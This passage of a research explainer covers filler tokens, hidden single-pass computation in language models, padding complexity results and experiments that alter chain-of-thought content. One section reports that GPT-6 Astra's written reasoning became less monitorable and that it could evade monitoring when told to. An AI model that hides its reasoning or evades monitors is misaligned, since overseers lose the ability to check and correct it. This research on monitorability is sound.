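Share recovered = 5.9 / 45.4 = 13%

The filler and the reasoning differ in length, so 13% isn't a fair estimate of what extra positions contribute to a chain of thought. Longer filler would probably not have raised that figure, since accuracy was 51.5% after counting to 1,000 and 50.2% after counting to 3,000. But if Greenblatt had limited the reasoning to a few hundred tokens, the model would presumably have solved fewer problems, and the filler's share of the benefit would have been larger. The other 87% includes the effects of both token feedback and content.

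Eight of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested on these problems improved significantly with filler at the 5% level. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.2 points, Opus 4 gained 7.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.7. Three of the eight results were weak, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and one such result could easily occur by chance in 17 tests. The smallest Claude models and most of the OpenAI models showed no clear gain. GPT-4 went from 16.6% to 16.9%, although it had improved on Sachan's word problems. Greenblatt chose the filler length of 300 because it worked well for Anthropic's models, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the others.

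The gains tended to be larger on program-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Opus 4.5 improved from 46.8% to 58.7% after counting to 100. Greenblatt points out that filler might help only with arithmetic. Even when it helped on problems that a person would find difficult for other reasons, the model's difficulty could have been the arithmetic. Too much filler sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 15.8% on the expressions with no filler and 11.0% after counting to 1,000.

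Gemini 3 Pro's score on the expressions fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, although it had gained 7 points on the competition problems. The fall is probably due to how Greenblatt had to test the model. Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning, so he tried to suppress it with a prefilled reply and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He later mentions that Gemini models reason much more often with some amounts of filler, so the score may have fallen because more answers included reasoning, not because the model became worse at arithmetic.

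### Questions that combine facts

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested filler on questions that require chaining two or more facts. A two-step example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing down 86.

| Model, January 2026 | Steps | Direct answer | After counting to 300 |
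| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

These gains are much larger than those on the competition problems, even though filler can't add serial depth. The models' layers must already have room for two or three steps in a row, and the filler must make those steps more likely to succeed. With four steps, every model scored at or near chance, with or without filler.

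The Gemini figures are less certain than the Claude ones. The company that passed Greenblatt's questions on to Google might not have reported all of the model's reasoning, so the model may have reasoned before some of the answers counted as direct. He puts the chance of a serious overestimate at a bit under 10%. He usually limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little space for hidden reasoning, and raising the limit didn't change the results much. The model also did badly on questions that are very hard without reasoning, as expected if it wasn't reasoning.

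Accuracy also depended on which facts the questions used. Opus 4's accuracy on two-step questions after filler rose from 31% to 52% with better-known facts, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A single percentage for "two-step reasoning" therefore doesn't mean much without the list of questions.

In July 2026, Brauer and colleagues reported that filler also helps some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

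| Task | Model | Direct answer | Best reported with filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Recall a name and pick out a letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Recall a name and pick out a letter | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
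| Solve a system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Filler roughly doubled the number of systems of equations that each model solved. Yet Greenblatt had found only a 2-point gain for DeepSeek V3 on competition problems and no clear gain on arithmetic expressions. A null result on one kind of problem is evidently poor evidence that a model can't use filler. The effect also isn't universal among large models. Alibaba's Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, but not on the additions.

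The order of the filler also mattered. On the task with one recalled fact, dots, counting and the alphabet all helped DeepSeek V3 about equally, but scrambled numbers or letters left its accuracy about 10 points lower. This suggests that the number of extra positions isn't all that matters. Brauer and colleagues suggest that a sequence works as long as it doesn't disrupt the model, and a familiar sequence is presumably less disruptive.

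Ordinary reasoning may help a model in the same way. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, studied why reasoning improves recall of simple facts that need no working out. They attribute the improvement partly to hidden computation over the reasoning tokens and partly to the model writing down related facts that prime the answer. On their account, both the extra computation and the content of the reasoning help, even in a task this simple.

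### Thirteen models and seventeen fillers

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models in July 2026, using ten worked examples and 1,000 problems per task. Their arithmetic task followed Greenblatt's. The table leaves out the three models whose answers they couldn't prefill.

| Model | Arithmetic, direct → counting to 100 | Multiplication, direct → counting to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
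| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

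Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic when Baherwani and colleagues put the filler in the model's reply, and 11.9 points when Greenblatt put it in the user's message. Placement therefore seems not to matter for this model. Because the two results agree closely, this is the best-established filler gain in the literature.

Small differences in the table are less reliable. The paper describes its margins of error as 95% intervals, but they are the size of one standard error, about half as wide. A true 95% margin for 1,000 problems at around 50% accuracy is about 3 points either way. Pairing makes the comparisons more precise, but a gain or loss of 3 points in a single row could still be noise.

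On arithmetic, only three models clearly benefited from filler, each gaining more than 8 points. All three could already solve at least 30% of the problems directly, but so could DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't benefit. Very strong models have almost no room to improve. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems right with a direct answer. The later GPT-6 Astra answers, without written reasoning, many chained questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, so experimenters will need harder problems to measure a filler gain in the newest models.

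Baherwani and colleagues tested all 17 filler sequences on Qwen3-235B. Every filler helped on a task that involved counting variables in code. None helped on arithmetic, and only some helped on multiplication. The ranking of fillers on multiplication also reversed with the number of worked examples in the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy with no examples but were among the most helpful fillers with ten.

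The reversal is less striking than it sounds because the examples also made the fillers' effects more similar. At 100 tokens, the effects of the 17 fillers had a standard deviation of 5.2 points with no examples and 1.2 points with ten. Worked examples may mainly teach the model to ignore whatever is odd about a sequence. A researcher who tested only random numbers would have reported that filler harms this model if they used no examples, but a small gain if they used ten.

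Effects were much larger in Qwen3.5-397B, which got 90.6% of the multiplications right when the researchers ran it on their own computers. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while the alphabet lowered it by 16 points, the word "pause" lowered it by 79, and animal names lowered it to zero. Accuracy fell because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced very long replies, not because it lost the ability to multiply. When the researchers mixed animal names with Fibonacci numbers, a mix with one quarter animal names was enough to make the replies so long that the server timed out. An accuracy score alone would make this look like a severe failure of reasoning, so experimenters should report how many replies broke the format and, if possible, score the rest separately.

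With no filler, the same model got 99.3% of those multiplications right through a commercial service, almost 9 points more than on the researchers' own computers. That difference is larger than most of the filler gains in the table, so it is risky to compare accuracies from different studies.

### A gain without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues also ran an experiment that makes filler gains harder to interpret. Because Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model, they could mask its attention to block the filler positions from receiving information from anything before the filler, including the question. The position that produced the answer could still receive information from all earlier positions.

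With no worked examples, the model got 57.3% of the multiplications right directly and 60.9% right after counting. With the mask blocking the filler positions' access to the two numbers, it got 60.7% right. Those positions couldn't have done any of the multiplication, yet almost the whole gain remained. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may change how the answer position spreads its attention, or may help by changing the tokens' positions.

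They repeated the test in separate runs where the model started from a lower accuracy. Counting raised accuracy from 41.8% to 47.2%, and accuracy with the mask was 48.8%. In another comparison, they let the filler positions read the question but not one another, which reduced the gain from 8.8 points to 6.1. This could mean the positions use each other's results, although a difference of under 3 points is weak evidence.

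The experiment covers one model and one task, and in some conditions filler produced no gain. With ten worked examples, for instance, the model did slightly worse after counting than when it answered directly, whether or not the researchers masked the examples. Still, the experiment shows that a gain from filler doesn't by itself prove that a model worked on the problem during the filler.

Opus 4.5 may be different. Filler after the question improved its accuracy on both multiplication and arithmetic, but filler before the question, which also has no access to the question, gave no clear gain on either. This is what we would expect if Opus 4.5 uses the extra positions to work on the problem. However, early filler is also further from the answer, which may instead explain why it didn't help. Outside researchers can't run the masking test on Opus 4.5 because Anthropic hasn't released its parameters.

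## What a language model computes while it reads filler

Filler gives a language model more parallel computation but not a longer chain of serial steps. Suppose, for example, that a model has only four layers, and each layer can do one step of arithmetic. The problem is to start with 3, then double the number and subtract 1, six times. The correct results are 5, 9, 17, 33, 65 and 129.

When the model answers directly, it does one step per layer, so it has only reached 33 by its fourth and last layer. If the experimenter inserts dots before the answer, the model can also work on the problem at each dot, but it only reaches 33 there too. The answer position can't use that 33, because each layer can only use states from the layer below and there is no fifth layer. The fourth layer at the answer position can use the 17 from the third layer at the dots, but that only gets the model to 33 again,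 however many dots there are.

If the model writes "33" as part of its reasoning, the number becomes input to the first layer at the next position, and two layers are enough to finish the problem.

| Layer | At each dot | At the answer, after dots | At the answer, after the model writes "33" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 129 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 129 |
| 4 | 33 | 33 | 129 |

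Having the model write the dots itself wouldn't help, because it would write the same token whether it had reached 33 or mistakenly reached 34.

Dots are more useful when a problem splits into separate parts. Suppose a model reads a list of 20 numbers and then has to find the one that gives 17 after three steps of doubling and subtracting 1. It can't start calculating while it reads the numbers, because the rule comes after them. With 20 dots after the question, it can test one number at each dot, finish all 20 calculations in the third layer and compare the results in the fourth. Without the dots, it would have to fit all 20 calculations into the few positions after the rule.

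We can't always tell whether a problem needs a long chain of steps. Doubling and subtracting 1 six times is the same as multiplying by 64 and subtracting 63, and 64 × 3 − 63 = 129. A model that had learned this shortcut could solve the first problem in two steps. To say what filler can't do, we need problems with no such shortcut, and we need complexity theory to find them.

### What theorists have proved

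Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. For parallel computation, they often use circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine some bits into one. A circuit's size is its total number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen in series. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, have a similar structure, in which layers provide depth and token positions provide width.

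The table lists the classes that matter for filler. Here n is the input length, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. All the circuits have polynomial size.

| Class | Problems it contains | Transformer that solves exactly these problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC⁰ | Those solvable at a fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | Fixed number of layers, polynomial filler, numbers of fixed precision |
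| TC⁰ | The same, but with gates that take a majority vote as well | Fixed number of layers, polynomial filler, precision that grows slowly with n |
| TCᵈ | Those solvable with the gates of TC⁰ at a depth that grows like (log n)ᵈ | As for TC⁰, but with some layers repeated about (log n)ᵈ times |
| P | Those an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps | A polynomial number of written reasoning tokens |

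Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved the results for TC⁰ and TCᵈ. They call filler "padding". For a fixed number of layers, their theorem is:

Transformers with at most nᵏ padding tokens, for any fixed k = TC⁰

Researchers already knew that a transformer with a fixed number of layers couldn't solve any problem outside TC⁰, even with filler. A circuit of fixed depth can simulate such a transformer, and adding filler makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the converse, that with enough filler a transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰.

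The proof uses the fact that every problem in TC⁰ can be written as a logical statement about positions in the input, such as "there are positions i, j and k for which the following is true". There are n³ ways to choose i, j and k from an input of length n. The proof assigns one choice to each padding token, and each layer evaluates one more part of the statement for all the choices at once. The number of layers depends on how complicated the statement is, not on the length of the input.

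For a 50-token question and a statement with three variables, this method would need 50³ = 125,000 filler tokens, whereas the experiments on language models mostly use a few hundred. Some problems have methods that need fewer tokens, but the theorem doesn't imply that 300 dots will help with any particular problem.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved the TC⁰ result in a different way and also proved the AC⁰ result. Their construction uses one filler token for every gate and every wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers to simulate each circuit layer.

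London and Kanade also proved that filler lets a fixed-precision transformer solve problems it couldn't solve otherwise. Without filler, a transformer has only n positions for an input of n tokens, which limits the size of the circuits it can imitate, and some problems in AC⁰ need bigger ones. This proof allows the model to have unrelated parameters for each input length. When they required a simple procedure to generate the parameters, they could prove an advantage only for a given number of layers and more than polynomial amounts of filler. With the growing precision that gives TC⁰, they couldn't prove an advantage, because too little is known about which problems need large TC⁰ circuits.

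They also show that, however many layers a fixed-precision transformer has, some deeper one can solve problems that the first can't solve with any polynomial amount of filler. So extra positions can't always make up for missing layers, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

The comparison with written reasoning depends on P being larger than TC⁰, which most theorists believe but London and Kanade (2025) treat as a conjecture. They cite earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and colleagues showing that a transformer that can write a polynomial number of reasoning tokens solves exactly the problems in P. One problem thought to lie outside TC⁰ is composing permutations, such as finding the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps. A model that writes down the order after each swap can keep track of the cups however long the series is.

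These theorems idealise the model. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, assume that attention goes only to the positions that match best. This is probably not a serious problem, since *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that similar results hold across attention types and model widths, provided the model has enough memory at each position to tell the positions apart.

More importantly, the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A model with 80 layers may have enough depth for every chain of steps in a typical maths problem, and the theorems don't predict the number of steps at which filler will stop helping. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

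### Training small models to use dots

The first gains from filler came from models trained with a dedicated token. In *Think before you speak* (2024), Goyal and colleagues pre-trained a model to process up to 50 "pause" tokens before responding. London and Kanade report that this improved the model's results on several benchmarks, including common-sense questions and primary-school maths. When Goyal and colleagues introduced the tokens only in fine-tuning, a shorter, later stage of training, the results were mixed.

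Pfau and colleagues were then the first to show that a standard transformer can use plain dots to solve problems that it fails without them. One of their two tasks was a version of the 3SUM problem. The model receives a list of two-digit items and has to determine whether any three add up to 00, adding each digit separately without carrying. In one example, the items are A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. We can solve it by adding every pair and checking whether the list contains the item that would bring the sum to 00.

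| Pair | Sum | Third item needed | In the list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is "true" because B + C + D = 00. No row of the table depends on another, so a model can work on all six pairs at once, one at each dot. It needs one layer to add each pair and another to look for the third item. The answer position can then check whether there was a match at any dot. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs but needs no more layers than a list of four.

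Pfau and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, with 4 layers and 34 million parameters. It reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed to solve the task without them, even though the researchers trained the no-filler models for five times as many steps. The advantage of dots grew with the length of the list, up to 12 items.

In the second task, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but the researchers had shifted the digits, and only the last token of the question specified the shift. The model therefore couldn't count the pairs while reading the list. It reached 94% with filler and again failed without it.

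The model needed special training to do this. Pfau and colleagues mixed examples containing dots with examples of written reasoning that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, as in the table. The written examples taught the model a method that also works in parallel. The researchers also tried more humanlike reasoning, in which the solver checks one digit at a time and chooses each step based on the results so far, but they report that this wasn't enough to teach the model to use dots.

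London and Kanade had the same difficulty with a simpler task, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. When they trained a two-layer model only on the final answer, it never did better than chance, with or without filler. They had to supply hints, from which the model learned to predict at the first filler token whether the string had at least one 1, at the second whether it had at least two, and so on. For the string 1011, the hints are yes, yes, yes, no, so there are three 1s and the answer is "odd".

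With one filler token per bit and these hints, the model did well on long strings, while a model without filler was guessing by 100 bits. The model without filler had to learn from different hints, though, so this comparison isn't entirely fair. A better comparison is with a model that had no filler but learned from the same hints and could use the whole string at every position. That model was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, then fell behind the model with filler. The extra positions therefore seem to have helped by adding working space, not only by letting the model compute after reading the whole string.

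London and Kanade concluded that ordinary models were unlikely to learn to use filler for hidden reasoning, since most reasoning in their training data goes step by step. This was reasonable given the failures of 2023. But Greenblatt later found that filler helped several commercial models that, as far as outsiders know, nobody had trained to use it. It isn't clear how they learned to.

### Reading the numbers in the dots

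Researchers can inspect the internal computations of open-weight models, which they can't do with those commercial models. Brauer and colleagues inspected DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using the four tasks whose results appear in the last section.

The task of adding a number to one recalled fact used only facts that the model could recall at least three times out of four when asked directly, so most failures should come from combining the numbers. The equations needed no recalled facts. In one problem, bec = 50, cad = 2 × bec − 21, and the model has to find 2 × cad − 29. The steps run 50, 100, 79, 158, 129. The prompt also defined variables that weren't needed for the answer. Kimi K2 got an easier version, with smaller numbers and only doubling, so its gain isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek V3's.

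Dots help with the equations even though each step needs the result of the one before. Filler probably helps here for the same reason it helps with Greenblatt's chained questions: the model already has enough layers to compute the whole chain, and filler makes the steps more reliable.

Brauer and colleagues first measured the model's attention. Without filler, the answer position directed up to 16% of its attention to the question (most of the rest went to the instructions and worked examples). With filler, this fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and 13–18% went to the filler dots instead. The dots attended to the question and to one another. Information seemed to pass from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

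They then read the hidden states with the logit lens. A model normally converts the hidden state from its last layer into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which shows the token that state most resembles. The researchers did this at every dot and every layer, looking for the numbers that the problem required.

When DeepSeek V3 correctly added the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum (80) in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the problem wrong, both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not. So it had usually recalled both numbers and failed to add them, which an experimenter couldn't have learned from the wrong answer alone.

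The researchers also tried to recover the numbers without knowing them in advance, because someone who searches thousands of hidden states for a 74 may well find one by chance. They subtracted what was common to all the problems from the readings, added up the results across all the dots and the upper half of the layers, and kept the 50 strongest tokens for each problem. Another language model then guessed the numbers from each list without seeing the question or the answer. One list included the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "Np", "93" and "5", which point to neptunium (element 93) and boron (element 5).

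The better of two guessing models recovered the hidden values this way in 82–94% of the problems that the tested model had answered correctly, depending on the task and tested model. When the researchers swapped the lists between problems, the success rate fell to around 1%, so the guesses depended on the hidden states of the particular problem. They also depended on context, since removing everything except numbers from the lists cut the success rate from 82% to 36% on the two-fact additions with DeepSeek V3.

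### Swapping the dots between questions

A number can be present in a hidden state without affecting the answer. To test whether the model used the information stored at the dots, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on two problems that added the same number to different facts. They then replaced the hidden states at the dots in one problem with those from the other, leaving the question unchanged. If the model used those states, its answer should move towards the other problem's answer.

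Over 500 pairs of problems with 100 dots, the transplant raised the other problem's answer from 96th to 11th most likely among all the tokens the model could have produced. In 13% of cases it became the model's answer. On the equations, the other problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th and became the model's answer in 6% of cases. The transplant changed the answer in some way 35% of the time, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced it. Complete replacement may be rare because the model can still read the original question, which conflicts with the transplanted information.

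For the two-fact additions, the researchers transplanted only some of the positions. With 50 dots, they had found the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions using the logit lens. (The extra three positions come from how the prompt divides into tokens.) The two problems in each pair had the same second number but different first numbers.

| Positions transplanted | Rise in rank of the other problem's answer | Complete replacements |
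| --- | --- | --- |
| All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first number was readable | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0% |

The effect came almost entirely from the positions where the logit lens had detected the number. A similar test on the second number gave nearly the same pattern. This is strong evidence that the model used the information the lens detected.

This is weaker evidence about why accuracy rose. With dots in the prompt, the model takes less information directly from the question, so it may depend on the dots without being more accurate because of them. In Baherwani and colleagues' masking test, which used another model and another task, a gain survived even though the filler positions had no access to the question. Running the same test on DeepSeek V3's equations would show how much of the gain comes from work done at the dots.

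If the computation at the dots does explain the gain, it may help because the model can keep several copies of a number. The first atomic number was available at a dozen positions, so a failure at one of them wouldn't necessarily make the answer wrong. Using separate positions could also keep the two numbers from interfering with each other. Without filler, both numbers were harder to read and weren't clearly separated.

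### A single pass, spread out

Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning. They tested DeepSeek V3 on 500 systems of equations under each of three conditions (a direct answer, 25 dots, and written steps) and used the logit lens to see where each number in the chain appeared.

When the model answered directly, the whole chain appeared at the answer position, with the early numbers in lower layers and the final answer in higher ones. In the example above, 50 and 100 would come first, then 79, then 158 and 129. With dots, the numbers appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but across many positions. With written steps, each number appeared just before the model wrote it.

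So the model seems to have done the same thing with the dots as it does in a direct answer, but with more token positions to do it in. It didn't work through the steps in order as written reasoning does, with 100 at one dot, 79 at the next and 158 at the one after. The limit on serial steps would lead us to expect this. The researchers describe the comparison as a visual summary of one task and don't claim it proves that the two methods are different algorithms.

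The study is also limited to tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, which the logit lens can read easily. A plan or a vague judgment might not correspond to any one token. The researchers did most of this work on compressed versions of the models, but the gains from filler remained after compression, and the main readings for the two-fact task were about the same in an uncompressed version of DeepSeek V3.

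### Models that repeat their layers

The limit on serial steps assumes that the model runs each layer once per position. A looped (or recurrent-depth) transformer runs some layers several times before it produces a token. For example, a model with 80 layers might run the first 20 once, the middle 40 three times and the last 20 once. The longest chain would then have 20 + 3 × 40 + 20 = 160 steps instead of 80, with no added parameters.

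A model can search a long way in a few rounds of computation if each round doubles the distance covered. Suppose the problem is whether a route exists between two towns on a map of one-way roads. The model starts with only the routes that are one road long. By joining these end to end, it can find all routes of up to two roads, then four, then eight. After ten rounds, it has covered routes of up to 1,024 roads. It needs space to store its results for every pair of towns, and filler tokens help provide it.

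This is the idea behind Merrill and Sabharwal's TCᵈ result. They proved that if the number of repeats grows in proportion to log n, a padded transformer can solve the route problem and every other problem in the class TC¹, which theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If the number can grow as any fixed power of log n, the transformer can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes padding as adding workspace and repetition as adding sequential depth.

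Repeated layers became a public issue on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, about the model that OpenAI released that week as GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the claim that Astra uses recurrent depth came from one anonymous source. Researchers worried that a model that can do more computation between tokens would write down less of its reasoning for people to check.

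OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra repeats layers, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further details. A week later, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still described the architecture as a rumour.

If Pachocki's figure is right, written reasoning remains by far the main source of serial steps. Suppose GPT-4's longest chain of serial steps was 80 per token (an invented figure) and Astra's is 160. Adding 100 dots would leave Astra's chain at 160 steps, but writing 100 tokens of reasoning would lengthen it to 16,160 (160 × 101).

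OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since confirmed a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI's *Safety Overview* adds that Astra could evade monitoring when told to, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need less reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that the model has become much better at doing things without written reasoning.

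None of this shows that repeated layers are responsible. A model can also do more in a single pass because it is larger or better trained. In a post quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026), Pachocki says he expects monitoring to weaken "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

A looped model, which repeats its layers, may do a fairly long chain of hidden steps even when it answers immediately, so written reasoning would add less on problems of moderate length. Dots would still add only parallel computation, because the chain at each position would end after the last repeat. But if a model passed its final hidden state from each position to the first layer of the next, it could carry a result from dot to dot, and filler could support a chain as long as the row of dots.

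An experimenter with an open-weight looped model could test this by varying the number of dots and the number of repeats separately on two kinds of problem. If the theory describes real models well, dots should help most with problems like 3SUM, which involve many short independent checks. Repeats should help most with long chains, and adding dots shouldn't change the chain length at which the model starts to fail.

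## Changing the words instead of removing them

Replacing the words with dots also removes token feedback, and suppression also takes effort, so neither test removes only the words. A second kind of experiment keeps the model writing, or the person talking, but changes the content of the words. If performance changes too, the content matters. Changing only certain content, such as intermediate results, checks or names, can also show which content matters.

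Researchers have made four changes of this kind to language models.

| Change | Content | Number of tokens | Token feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same reasoning, longer or shorter | About the same | Varies | Present if the model writes the text, absent if the experimenter supplies it |
| Wrong or irrelevant steps | Varies | About the same | Present if the model writes the text, absent if the experimenter supplies it |
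| Learned symbols instead of words | Nothing a person can read | Far fewer than with words | Present |
| Question repeated | Nothing new | Increases | None before the answer |

### The same reasoning in more words

If extra tokens help regardless of their content, a long version of a solution should beat a short version of the same solution. Models tend to write more when they are struggling, so simply comparing a model's long answers with its short ones doesn't test this. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, therefore had 25 models answer each question many times. For each question, they paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model read the answers with the numbers masked and judged whether the plans matched, and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judgments on 6,065 pairs.

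The table gives the accuracy of the longer answers minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Type of model | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most models trained to reason | −0.5 points | −0.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 points | −2.4 points |

The extra length made almost no difference for most reasoning models. It did help a family of small models that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. Other groups' models, built from the same starting point with the same recipe, showed no such benefit, so it seems to be specific to DeepSeek's versions. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, longer answers also helped models without reasoning training, with Mistral-7B gaining 7.9 points. The evidence for such models on MATH-500 is unsettled,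 because the longer answers did significantly worse when Opus chose the pairs but not when the first judge did.

Wang and Reid also had language models label the function of the extra text in each longer answer, without telling them which answers were correct. Restating or elaborating a step was no more common when the longer answer won than when it lost. Checking a step, or substituting a result back into the problem, was more common in wins for the DeepSeek family and, to some extent, for other reasoning models. Because a check adds new content, two answers with the same plan didn't always have the same content. The comparison rules out a general benefit from 50% more tokens and the extra feedback they bring. It can't show what the first few words of reasoning contribute, because even the short answers contained a full solution.

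Another of their experiments does test the first few words. Starting from correct solutions to GSM8K problems, they had Qwen3-32B write out the reasoning at several lengths, stopping before the final step. Six models, including Qwen3-32B, then read one version and completed the answer. An outline of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer. Five of the six models hadn't chosen any of those words, so token feedback can't explain their gains. But the outlines contained correct intermediate results that a weaker model might never have reached alone.

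In the same experiment, the researchers padded the short outline to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text. They compared the padded version with the outline alone and with a fuller, roughly 139-word version of the reasoning.

| Model | Effect of adding padding to the outline | Advantage of fuller reasoning over the padded outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 points | +24.7 points |
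| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

This comparison nearly holds token count and feedback fixed while changing the content. All six models did better with the relevant text, although it followed the same steps as the outline. Spelling the steps out helped Mistral most and the strongest Qwen model least, perhaps because a strong model can work out the missing details itself. Only Mistral clearly gained from the padding. These models are fairly small, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from filler in larger ones.

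Wang and Reid put more weight on another, less convincing finding. They rewrote models' reasoning in short and long forms, and accuracy was usually 1 to 4 points higher with the long forms. When they replaced every number with a placeholder, this advantage typically tripled. They take this as evidence that the prose itself helps. But replacing the numbers in "6 + 8 = 14" leaves only placeholders and symbols, while the long form still describes someone who had toys and acquired more. The two forms no longer had the same content, so the tripling can't show how much extra words contribute when the content is the same.

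### Wrong steps and another maze's steps

A more direct way to test whether the content matters is to make it wrong. Lanham and colleagues had a language model add a mistake to one sentence of a chain of thought, then had the original model continue from there. In the problem about TV owners, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The text stayed roughly the same length and the model still wrote the later steps, so the main change was in the content.

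They scored each set of questions from 0 (never) to 1 (always) by how often a mistake changed the final answer, averaged over the places where the mistake could occur. The algebra problems scored 0.52 and easy science questions scored 0.07. The model evidently used the content of its written reasoning on the algebra problems, but its science answers hardly depended on it. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, however, because the model may have ignored the mistake or noticed it and recovered.

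The content of the reasoning can also change many answers without making them more accurate on average. A set of logic questions had the second-highest score for dependence on the words, 0.31, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only 1 point. In the supplied-text experiments, a single wrong step lowered models' accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions requiring general knowledge, models given a wrong step were 9 to 34 points less accurate than when they answered directly. A model that only needed the extra positions shouldn't have done worse with wrong words than with none.

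Lanham and colleagues also changed the wording of the reasoning while keeping its meaning. A second model paraphrased the early part of it without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed about the same, which counts against the idea that the particular wording carries useful information beyond its meaning.

Training on meaningless steps gives a very different result. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a route through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some learned only from mazes and their routes. Others learned to write a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that explores promising squares and keeps track of the distance travelled, before giving the route. For a third group, the researchers paired each maze and its correct route with a search record from a different maze.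 The table gives the percentage of test mazes that each model solved after training on 500,000 mazes without loops.

| Test mazes | Trained on routes only | Trained on correct records | Trained on other mazes' records |
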